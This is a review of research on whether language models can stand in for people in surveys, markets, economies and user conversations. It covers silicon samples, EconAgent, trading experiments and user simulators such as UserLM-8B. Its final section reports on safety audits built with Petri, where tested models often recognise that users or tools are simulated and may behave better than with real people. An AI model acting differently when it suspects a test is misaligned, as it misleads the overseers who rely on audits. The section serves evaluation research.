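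Horton and colleagues have two further replies. First, the models without personas got the dictator games wrong even though the 2002 paper was almost certainly in their training data, so training on a result does not guarantee that a model will repeat it. This is good evidence against simple recitation, but it also means that those models simulated the players poorly. Second, memorising can be useful. A student who has memorised the solution to one game will fail when the payoffs change, but one who has memorised the definition of an equilibrium can solve unfamiliar games. Only tests on new cases can show which student a model resembles.

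The cleanest tests use outcomes that nobody knew when the model made its prediction. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares forecasts for 14 races. The simulated polls had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for same-day averages of real polls. With only 14 races, luck could explain much of that difference, and the real polls did not do well either. The result also fits the earlier pattern of good answers on Trump's approval and bad ones on newer questions. A model can learn the president's approval rating from published polls, but it can't do the same for a question that pollsters have rarely asked.

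Models have done better at forecasting the results of experiments. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) cites new work by the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that language models predicted the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. Old results in the training data cannot directly explain that accuracy. But a model may forecast a result from its knowledge of similar experiments, as an expert would, without reproducing how any participant would behave.

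### A changed price changes the rest of the story

George Gui and Olivier Toubia raised a different objection in 2023, which applies even to questions no model has seen before. Suppose a researcher asks simulated customers whether they would buy a coffee, first at $3 and then at $9. The researcher changes only the price, but the prompt leaves out many other details, and at $9 the model may assume a fancier café, a more expensive city or a richer customer. Any of these could make the purchase more likely and hide the effect of the price.

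Let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be the two prices, $y$ a purchase and $x$ everything else that matters. In an ideal experiment, $x$ has the same distribution at both prices, and the effect is

$$\sum_x \bigl[P(y \mid t_1, x) - P(y \mid t_0, x)\bigr]P(x).$$

In the simulation, the model fills in $x$ after reading the price, so the researcher gets

$$\sum_x P(y \mid t_1, x)P(x \mid t_1) - \sum_x P(y \mid t_0, x)P(x \mid t_0).$$

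The two agree if the price doesn't affect how the model fills in the details the prompt leaves out. Running the prompt more times doesn't narrow the gap between them.

In one experiment, Horton and colleagues asked 43 models to hire a dishwasher from two candidates, one with a year's experience and one with none. In half the scenarios, a minimum wage raised any wage request below $15 an hour to $15. When the prompt gave no typical wage, the minimum wage increased the experience of the person hired by about one month on average. When the prompt gave a typical wage of $12, the increase was about three months. Horton and colleagues explain the difference in Gui and Toubia's terms. Without a stated typical wage, they say, the models may infer one from the candidates' requests, which the minimum wage changes.

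In their defence, they argue that a human manager who is not told the going rate would also guess it from the applications. In their view, the simulated experiment correctly measures the effect of changing the prompt, and the open question is how far the result generalises, as it is for a laboratory experiment with human subjects.

This works better for guesses about the situation than for facts about the person. In an experiment with real shoppers, random assignment ensures that those who see the $9 coffee are, on average, no richer than those who see the $3 one. If the prompt doesn't state a simulated shopper's income, the model may assume a higher income when the coffee costs more. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating more of the background, as with the $12 wage, but they have to know which facts matter, and the result then holds for the background they chose.

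Even when a simulated result points in the same direction as the human one, the match may be weak evidence of faithfulness. A field experiment by Horton also found that minimum wages lead employers to hire more productive workers. But once a minimum wage makes both dishwashers cost $15, any employer with a slight preference for experience will choose the experienced one, so the standard *Homo economicus* model predicts the same result.

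### Too little variety within groups, and the wrong differences between them

Bisbee and colleagues obtained averages from ChatGPT that were close to those in the election study, but its answers varied less than those of real respondents. The relationships between variables, which social scientists usually care about more, often differed significantly from those in the study. Small changes in the prompt altered the results, and so did running the same prompt at different times over three months.

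In principle, a language model's answers could vary as much as people's do. Horton and colleagues note that a model works more like a random number generator than like an average. A model trained on random numbers between 0 and 1 reported by millions of people should produce numbers across the whole range, not keep answering 0.5. The training objective rewards reproducing this spread, but the finished models do not do so. In the snow-shovel experiment, the model gave the same answer all 100 times for about half of the 24 combinations of price and political outlook. Some of that unanimity could be realistic, since few socialists would defend charging $100 for a shovel, but real people are unlikely to be unanimous so often.

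Narrow answers undermine one of the uses that Horton and colleagues recommend, planning the size of a real experiment. By a common rule of thumb, each of two groups needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

participants, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers and $\delta$ is the difference that the researcher hopes to detect. If the simulated answers have half the spread of real ones, the researcher will recruit a quarter of the people needed and will probably miss the effect.

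Pew found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to present some answers as nearly universal (Smith et al., *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026). A model that has every Republican give the typical Republican answer will produce both errors.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics from health to crime, and found a less uniform pattern. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and compressed them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, their answers showed none of the real differences between groups. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job,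 and for racial and ethnic minorities.

Ratto also found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. For example, if 57% of men and 63% of women support a policy, assigning 60% to both is wrong by 3 points each time. A model that estimates 50% for men and 70% for women correctly shows that women are more supportive, but it is wrong by 7 points each time. The baseline is demanding because it uses the real survey's average, which someone who simulates a survey to avoid running one would not have. But a researcher who already has a national figure would get more accurate estimates by applying it to every group than by asking one of these models to break it down.

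Horton and colleagues suspect that demographic personas are the wrong tool. An instruction such as "respond as a 30-year-old male" requires the model to predict how age and sex affect the decision, and where it can't, it may produce a caricature. An instruction to care only about the total payoff requires the model to infer much less. Benjamin Manning and Horton found that personas based on social preferences improved predictions in the dictator games, while adding hobbies or favourite television shows did little. Personas based on preferences suit an economist with a theory to explore. But a pollster who wants to know what Black adults think of a new law has no such theory to put in the prompt, and demographic errors do the most harm in polling.

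### What a silicon sample measures

Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, thinks that language models are very good at forecasting but sees no reason to believe that they measure anything. Recht defines a forecast as a prediction of something that will happen and that anyone can then count, whereas a measurement has to be tied to something that exists now. For example, an analyst can forecast an election from economic growth and the president's approval rating without talking to any voters. Nobody would call that forecast a measurement of public opinion, even if it were excellent.

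People can look at the same evidence and disagree because only some simulated results can be checked against real ones. Vivalt's forecasts and the Senate forecasts can be checked against outcomes. If nobody has put a question to the public, the credibility of a silicon sample's answers depends entirely on how the method did on other questions. Horton and colleagues would not object, since they regard simulations as theory and want real data to confirm them. When researchers have some human answers, they can use them to correct the simulated ones statistically. Doubt about such untested answers matters most for companies that sell simulated respondents as a replacement for surveys.

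Recht also criticizes the surveys themselves. Pollsters cannot collect truly random samples, and they rely on their own models to correct for the people who do not answer. When Pew's simulated and human respondents disagreed, Recht asked which of them was right and whether anyone should trust an online panel. That is a fair question for the study of plant-based meat, which drew its samples from a single recruitment site, so part of the gap could come from unrepresentative people. Surveys still have an advantage over simulations, though, because a person who answers badly has an opinion that a pollster might bring out by going back with a better question.

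## Simulated markets and economies compared with real ones

Simulated survey respondents answer separately, so one bad answer leaves the others unchanged. In a simulated market, each choice changes the prices, wages or offers that everyone else faces next. An error in how a model imitates one person can therefore shrink or grow as the others react to it.

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, compared language models with people in two laboratory markets where this effect is easy to calculate. Six participants forecast a price, and a formula turns their average forecast, $\bar p^e_t$, into the actual price. In a market like the stock market, high forecasts lead people to buy, which raises the price. In a market like farming, they lead producers to grow more, which lowers it. Apart from a small random term, the two formulas are

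$$p_t=\tfrac{20}{21}\left(\bar p^e_t+3\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_t=\tfrac{20}{21}\left(123-\bar p^e_t\right).$$

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60 in both markets. If everyone instead forecasts the last price plus 1, the first market drifts up and settles at 80, while the second settles at about 59.5. The same bias causes an error of 20 in the first market and about 0.5 in the second.

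Whether the participants share the bias also matters. When six forecasters make independent errors, their average is off by about 40% as much as a typical forecaster, but averaging does nothing to reduce an error that all six make. Simulations are prone to shared errors because one language model often plays every participant.

### One month in a simulated economy

Li, Gao and colleagues (2023) simulated 240 months of a small economy in *EconAgent*, with GPT-3.5 playing each of 100 households. In one example prompt, the model plays Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York in February 2001. Mills can earn $84,144.58 this month, less than last month because of "deflation of the labor market". The prompt also lists last month's spending and taxes, savings of $12,456.42, an interest rate of 3% and the current price of essential goods. The model must reply with two numbers between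 0 and 1: how willing Mills is to work, and what share of savings and income Mills will spend on essential goods.

A program does the rest. It uses the first number as the probability that Mills works this month. Each household that works earns a wage and produces 168 units of goods, one for each working hour. The program taxes incomes and shares out the revenue equally. It then compares the total demand for goods, $D$, with the stock, $G$:

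$$\bar\varphi=\frac{D-G}{\max(D,G)}.$$

If demand exceeds the stock, prices rise by a random fraction between zero and $0.10\,\bar\varphi$, and wages rise by a random fraction between zero and $0.05\,\bar\varphi$. If demand falls short, both fall in the same way. Households then buy in random order until everyone has had a turn or the goods run out. The new prices and wages go into the next month's prompts. Once a quarter, the model writes a short reflection on the economy for each household. Once a year, a simulated bank resets the interest rate.

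Li and colleagues compared EconAgent's results with two regularities from real economies. Under the Phillips curve, wages grow more slowly when unemployment is high, and in EconAgent the correlation between wage growth and unemployment was −0.62. Under Okun's law, output falls when unemployment rises, and the corresponding correlation was −0.92. Inflation stayed between −5% and 5% after the third year. When they put households that followed hand-written rules into the same economy, inflation sometimes passed 20%, and wages grew faster when unemployment was higher, the opposite of the Phillips curve.

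### What a 5% spending error does

EconAgent's price rule shows how a modest bias can add up. Suppose real households would buy exactly what is available, so that prices stay flat, but each simulated household tries to spend 5% too much. Then $\bar\varphi = 0.05/1.05 \approx 0.048$. The average monthly price rise is half the maximum, or $0.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.048 \approx 0.24\%$, and over a year

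$$1.0024^{12}-1 \approx 2.9\%.$$

If the gap lasts for the full 20 years, prices end up about 77% too high. A 5% error in one household's spending would look minor in a test of individual behaviour, but in a simulated economy it creates an inflation problem that the real economy does not have.

Now suppose the errors are independent and each household is as likely to spend 5% too little as 5% too much. With 100 households that spend similar amounts, total demand is typically off by only 0.5%. The direction of the error varies from month to month, so most of the resulting price changes cancel.

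Even if the households share a tendency to overspend, it might not last, because prices rise faster than wages under these rules and the prompts tell households about inflation. If they cut back in response, inflation could look realistic even though the spending habits behind it were wrong.

### Whether the right curve means the right mechanism

EconAgent was almost guaranteed to reproduce Okun's law. It calculates output as the number of working households times 168, so if unemployment rises from 4% to 8%, output falls by 4.2%, whatever the reason. Households that decided at random whether to work would produce the same relationship.

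The Phillips curve is better evidence because part of the design works against it. When fewer households work, they produce fewer goods, and the shortage pushes wages up. Wages can fall only if household spending drops by more than output. Li and colleagues found that the simulated households spent a smaller share of their money in the year with the highest unemployment than in the year with the lowest. This behaviour is plausible, and the hand-written rules did not produce it.

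This mechanism still differs from the usual explanation of the curve, in which employers raise wages when workers are scarce. EconAgent has no employers, so an economist could not use it to study a hiring subsidy, for example. Nobody loses a job either. Every household can work every month, and the unemployed are those that the random draw kept at home, although the next prompt to such a household contains the words "became unemployed". Official statistics instead count people as unemployed if they want work and can't find it.

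Simpler models can also partly reproduce these patterns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two rule-based models they compared with EconAgent do so in their original, more complex economies. These models may have failed in EconAgent's economy only because their rules do not transfer well.

A simulation may also match real data because the results were in the model's training data, as with famous experiments. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, call such leakage a serious risk when researchers compare a simulation with known patterns. EconAgent's pandemic test is especially exposed to it. Simulated unemployment surged when Li and colleagues added a sentence saying that the US government had declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, but GPT-3.5's training data almost certainly included reports of the layoffs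 that spring.

Even without leakage, a simulated market can produce a realistic price curve for reasons that wouldn't apply in a real one. In one of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' markets, GPT-3.5 produced a bubble that grew and burst much as bubbles do in markets with human participants. The price stopped rising when one simulated forecaster lowered its forecast by 2.5 euros, even though it wrote that the price would "rise further". Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to randomness in how the model generates text.

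### Markets with a human benchmark

Laboratory markets allow a stricter test because researchers know the rules and have records of what people did under them. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that a few rounds of trading can bring prices close to the level that balances supply and demand, even when each trader knows only their own price limit. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had private limits from $0.75 to $3.25. Traders took turns at random to post offers, and a buyer who met the lowest asking price bought at that price. In theory, each round should produce six trades at about $2.00, for a total gain of $7.50.

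| Traders | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

Dispersion here is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. GPT-5.4 did badly because its traders kept improving their offers by a cent instead of closing a deal. One trader loses little by holding out, but when everyone did it, the market realised as little as 36% of the possible gains in a round. The smallest model came closest to the human pattern. The human figures come from a single series of rounds, while the others are averages over ten runs, but decades of later experiments have found that human traders converge.

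Researchers have used asset markets to test whether models reproduce people's mistakes. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran 19 human markets for an asset worth 14 units and compared them with markets of 20 identical simulated traders. People created large bubbles, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept prices close to 14. Henning and colleagues advise against using simulated markets to mimic human data or to pilot experiments.

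Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found more variety when they tested 15 models in a forecasting market for an asset worth 60. Human participants had formed bubbles in five of six markets. Five of the models also formed bubbles, three, including Gemini 3 Flash, priced the asset at or very near 60, and the other seven formed no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues suggest that models form bubbles only when they are capable enough to project a trend but not capable enough to work out what the asset is worth.

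Qwen3-14B's bubbles were close to the human ones in size and frequency. But they took about 7 periods to form, compared with 16 for people, and after the peak the price took about 9 periods to halve, compared with 3. A researcher would have needed the human results to know which of the 15 models to pick.

Testing models separately did not show how they would behave together. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of the six formed bubbles when tested separately, but the mixed market formed bubbles in about half of 50 runs with the same setup. Someone who ran it only once could have concluded either that it was stable or that it was prone to crashes.

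### Agents that act for people

Gemini 3 Flash's steady forecast of 60 is a poor imitation of a human trader's forecasts, but an investor might want an agent that forecasts this way. Researchers use many market simulations to study agents that trade on someone's behalf, and those agents have to serve their owners well, whether or not they behave as the owners would.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which AI agents act for customers and businesses. In one example, a customer wants a restaurant that serves empanadas and agua fresca and has free parking. The customer's agent searches a catalogue and messages several restaurants' agents. At first, neither the restaurants' prices nor the customer's budget is visible to the other side. A restaurant's agent replies with its menu, listing empanadas at $10, and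 can send a formal order proposal. The customer's agent then accepts an offer and pays.

Bansal and colleagues compared customers' gains with the best possible result. The leading models came close to it only when the search worked ideally, and did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. This bias is a fault in a shopping agent whether or not people share it, but it would make a simulated shopper less faithful only if people don't. The experiment can't show how a human market would behave, because it has no human shoppers and its customers and businesses are invented.

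### How researchers validate these simulations

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language models played interacting people. A single person classified the studies. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked believable, and 15 of those used no other kind. Some had a language model judge the result. Most of the 35 simulated conversations, social networks or group behaviour, not economies. But 14 used a comparison with well-known social patterns as a main check, which is close to what EconAgent does with its two curves.

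Larooij and Törnberg note that several mechanisms can explain the same large-scale pattern. They therefore ask researchers to validate the part of the model that matters for its purpose, use human data, and report several runs. An earlier version of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that most studies relied on a single run and attributed this to the cost of computing. Their later example weakens that explanation, since 100 agents interacting ten times in each of 100 steps would cost about $5 per run at the cheapest OpenAI prices of June 2025.

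Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, accept the criticism of these simulations and add that a realistic result must also hold when the setup changes slightly. They had GPT-5.2 play a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Changing the format of the persona but not its meaning shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point. They propose that researchers test more variations for stronger claims, and the most for policy advice.

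Other researchers claim less for their models. *SimCity* (2025) simulates a city with households, firms, a government and a central bank. The simulation matches a checklist of macroeconomic patterns, but the paper states that it is not calibrated with real data and does not predict reality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that EconAgent only replicates known patterns and needs more realistic responses to small policy changes.

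A third reply is to use more data. *AgentEconomist* (2026) adds the firms that EconAgent lacks and bases its households on survey records of real ones. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers that researchers checked against census and labour statistics. Such data can correct a simulation's starting point and overall levels, but predicting the effects of a new tax also requires evidence that simulated people respond to changes as real people do.

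Saxena and colleagues make the most persuasive defence, arguing that economists' usual assumptions are unrealistic too. Standard theory often assumes that people forecast prices without systematic error, and Qwen3-14B matched the human bubbles better than any version of that assumption did. This is a fair comparison for a model meant to replace the assumption. But Qwen3-14B was the best match among 15 candidates in one market, so its advantage needs to hold in a second market before economists rely on it.

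## Simulated messages compared with real conversations

Simulated traders can produce a realistic price curve even when they don't behave like real people, so some researchers check what each simulated person writes. They start with recorded conversations between people and AI assistants, have a simulator write the person's side, and compare the two versions. Many use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

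In the simplest version of the design, the simulator sees a real conversation up to some point and writes only the next message. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 simulated the last user message of 1,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-5 mini then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the simulated ones 2.94.

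This version allows an exact comparison, but the simulator never has to build on its own earlier messages. In other studies, researchers give the simulator only the person's goal and let it hold a whole conversation with an assistant. The simulated conversation soon departs from the recorded one, so the researchers compare large sets of conversations instead of single messages.

### How UserLM-8B learned to write like a user

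Naous and colleagues built UserLM-8B from 478,498 English WildChat conversations. They first removed near-duplicates, since one prompt template alone appeared in 81,196 conversations. They then split the rest by person, so that no person's messages appeared in both the training and test data.

GPT-4o read each conversation and summarized the person's intent. In one of the examples it was given to follow, a person had typed "List to me 5 beautiful sights in Algeria", and the intent was to get recommendations of places to see in Algeria. The intent leaves out the number five and the word "beautiful" so that the simulator can supply different details each time.

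They then "flipped" each conversation, training the model on the person's turns instead of the assistant's. A conversation with three messages from the person became four examples:

1. Given the intent, write the first message.
2. Given the intent, the first message and the reply, write the second message.
3. Given everything up to the second reply, write the third message.
4. Given everything up to the third reply, end the conversation.

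To see how well the model had learned, Naous and colleagues measured its perplexity on messages from people outside the training data. If the messages consist of $N$ pieces of text, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to piece $i$ in light of what came before, perplexity is

$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}.$$

A model that gave every piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. On WildChat, UserLM-8B scored 4.33 and Llama 3 8B Instruct, an assistant of the same size, scored 21.40. Training on other WildChat users gave UserLM-8B an advantage, but it also predicted the messages better on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, where it scored 7.42 and Llama scored 36.29. Telling the models the user's intent lowered every model's perplexity, so knowing even a vague goal makes a person's words easier to predict.

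### Six tests of conversation

Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts real messages, so Naous and colleagues added six tests of how it behaves when it writes its own. All scores are percentages, and higher is better except for overlap with the intent.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of opening messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
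| Gradual disclosure (overlap with the intent) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending where the real person did | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Naturalness | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the intent | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

The diversity score is high when opening messages share few words. The score for ending conversations combines precision and recall, and GPT-4o scored close to zero because it almost never ended one. The naturalness score is how likely a message is to be human-written, according to Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

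In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, such as what nickname Beauty's monster had. The assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. If the simulator then offers an answer, it has gone back to acting as an assistant, which GPT-4o did in about 61% of cases. In the intent test, the user asks who sang a certain song, and the assistant suggests exploring unusual musical instruments instead. The simulator passes if it keeps to its original question.

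The disclosure test is the weakest of the six. It measures how many of the intent's words appear in the user's messages, and gives a good score for low overlap on the assumption that people rephrase their goals and reveal them gradually. But a simulator that left out half of what it was supposed to ask for would also score well.

The naturalness result has partly held up with newer models. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of Pangram on longer samples of each conversation. It classed as human-written 85% of the text from real users, 40% from UserLM-8B and 8% from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger assistant than GPT-4o. UserLM-8B still scores well above the prompted assistant, but no longer close to real users.

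### Whether better assistants make worse simulators

Naous and colleagues conclude more broadly from these experiments that better assistants make worse simulators. Their best evidence comes from training two versions of their simulator on a million examples of how users write, one starting from the base model and the other from the post-trained assistant. With 8 billion parameters (weights), the version that started as an assistant scored 56.5% on naturalness, compared with 80.2% for the other. Assistant habits evidently persisted through the training.

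The evidence on size and capability is more mixed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant predicted PRISM users worse than the 1-billion-parameter one (36.29 against 20.80), and GPT-4o left its role far more often than GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o did better on diversity, disclosure and naturalness. Naous and colleagues count two wins out of six tests for GPT-4o and one for the larger Llama assistant, but their figures show three for each, although two of the Llama margins are negligible. Being a better assistant did not reliably help a model simulate users, but these results don't show that it reliably hurts.

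### What a lower score shows

Naous and colleagues also tested whether the choice of simulator changes an assistant's score. They ran 65 tasks, each a maths word problem or a short Python program, ten times with each simulator. GPT-4o was the assistant throughout, and it succeeded if any solution it offered during the conversation was correct. It solved 74.6% of the tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. The researchers consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people.

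There is another possible explanation. As Gul and colleagues point out, a simulator that leaves out requirements can make an assistant look bad when the simulator is at fault. Nobody can solve a maths problem with a number missing. The results for each kind of task, which Naous and colleagues give in an appendix, suggest that this happened:

| Task | Simulator | Share of the task's information revealed | Assistant's score |
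|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GPT-4o | 97.1% | 85% |
| Maths | UserLM-8B | 76.5% | 46% |
| Code | GPT-4o | 79.1% | 70% |
| Code | UserLM-8B | 76.6% | 63% |

In the maths problems, every piece of information was necessary. If a problem has five pieces and the simulator reveals each independently with probability 0.765, the assistant receives all five in only $0.765^5 \approx 26\%$ of conversations. If the probability is 0.971, it receives all five in 86%. Omissions probably cluster in certain conversations, which would explain how the assistant still solved 46% of the problems. Even so, missing information alone could account for the whole drop in maths. The overall averages imply that maths made up about a third of the tasks, so it contributed roughly 12 of the 17 points lost in the overall score.

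The coding result is better evidence for the original claim, because the two simulators revealed almost the same share of the information and the score still fell by 7 points. UserLM-8B also added demands to the task in 45.5% of coding conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. It might supply a test case or insist on naming the function "rabbit". Real programmers make such requests too, but they may not make them this often.

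Naous and colleagues also restricted UserLM-8B for this experiment. They discarded any message longer than 25 words, because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem at once, and they stopped the model from ending conversations. These rules force the simulated user to split up its request, whereas a real person with a maths problem might paste in the whole thing.

Later measurements suggest that both kinds of simulator differ from real users, with UserLM-8B conveying too little of its goal and prompted assistants revealing too much of theirs at the start. Gul and colleagues broke the goals of 2,000 real conversations into smaller requirements. UserLM-8B conveyed 64% of them and real users 96%. For goals with seven requirements, UserLM-8B conveyed 47% and real users 99%. The human figures are high partly because the requirements came from what those same people had written. Comparing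 how early the requirements appear avoids some of this problem. In conversations of up to six turns, real users gave 56% of the requirements in their first message, while two prompted assistants gave 70 to 77%.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar difference when they collected 2,124 conversations with people and 1,856 with simulated users on tasks such as planning a trip or a meal. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups did not have identical tasks or assistants, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

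An assistant prompted to play the user therefore tends to make the other assistant's job too easy, and UserLM-8B can make it impossible by leaving things out. GPT-4o's success rate with real users may well lie between 57.4% and 74.6%, but Naous and colleagues did not have people try the 65 tasks. A simulator that leaves things out can still be useful for other purposes. Suh and colleagues, for instance, got better assistants by training them with a fine-tuned simulator than with role-playing models. The later UserLM-2.0, by Gul and colleagues, is rewarded during training for covering the whole goal.

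### Comparing the whole range of behaviour

A simulator could write believable messages and still play the same kind of user every time. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators for this in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They gave each simulator the users' goals from 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had it talk to an assistant.

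A language model then described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, reacted to answers, gave background and expressed themselves. Mehri and colleagues turned the descriptions into lists of numbers and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. One cluster might hold people who issue short commands, and another those who thank the assistant after every answer. If $P(c)$ is the share of real users in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each with their average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

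$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\frac12\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

The measure is zero if simulated and real users show the same behaviours equally often. It rises when simulated users lack a common human behaviour or show one that is rare in people. As a baseline, Mehri and colleagues compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Users compared with real ones | Coding | Writing |
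|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion (trained simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8B (trained simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.364 | 0.520 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Every simulator differed much more from real users than real users differed from each other. UserLM-8B was closest to real users in writing, but its training data overlap with the test conversations, so its result probably overstates how closely it matches them. A simple classifier given the behaviour descriptions could tell real users from simulated ones 91% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator.

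Mehri and colleagues looked at which clusters caused the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. The model did well at asking for alternatives, rejecting proposals and pointing out errors. But it seldom produced the terse, businesslike orders that real users give, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users mostly leave out.

These results weaken the claim that better assistants are worse simulators. The strongest commercial models were among the closest to people. Larger models did consistently better in the Gemma and gpt-oss families but worse in the Llama family, and Qwen showed no steady trend. Post-training still seems to make models worse simulators. In a preliminary experiment on writing, the base version of Qwen3.5 4B came closer to real users than the post-trained version did.

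The simulators also resembled one another. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, less than half the distance between the best simulator and real users. Getting the same result with two simulators is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since both may have the same flaw. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation helped a little, lowering the coding figure to 0.226.

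Part of the gap may come from the assistants rather than the simulators. The real users talked to versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5 122B, which presumably made fewer mistakes for them to correct. The baseline does not account for this, because both groups of real users had the older assistants. However, a better assistant seems unlikely to explain all the extra thanks and greetings.

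Adding personas does not close the gap between simulated and real messages. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) repeated the coding comparison with five models and gave each simulated user a random persona suited to coding. The gap grew for four of the five, including GPT-5.5. It shrank for all five when the instructions instead described behaviour found in real chats. A simulated user's job and hobbies are evidently a poor guide to how that person would talk to a chatbot.

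Human readers can also miss differences between simulated and real conversations. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on support chats between customers and staff of a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers found conversations from the best of these models about as realistic as real ones. A classifier trained to tell the two apart did so with 97.7% accuracy, and it was never wrong about conversations by GPT-4o mini. The models had written both sides of these conversations, so some of the clues may have come from the simulated staff. When the models simulated only a single customer message, the classifier's accuracy fell to 92.9% for GPT-4o mini and 63.6% for the best small model, where guessing would give 50%.

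### When the tested model recognises the simulation

A classifier can spot simulated users without affecting the test, but if the model being tested spots them, it may behave better than it would with a real person. Researchers worry about this most in safety audits, which look for behavior such as deceiving users or sabotaging work.

Many of these audits use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. One language model, the auditor, receives a scenario, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses. A judge model then scores the conversation for misconduct. According to *Donating open source Petri*, Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute also uses it.

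One of the two main ways researchers measure recognition is to count how often the tested model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test. This can miss suspicions that the model doesn't write down. In Petri simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most of the models tested raised the possibility, in more than half of the samples, that services such as GitHub were simulated. That count includes passing doubts as well as firm conclusions.

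The other way is to show a model an audit next to a real conversation and ask which is real. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use the term "realism win rate" for the share of comparisons in which the model picks the audit. If audits were indistinguishable from real use, the rate would be 50%. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had each model judge the audits in which it was tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the ordinary Petri audit over the real conversation 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 10% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%.

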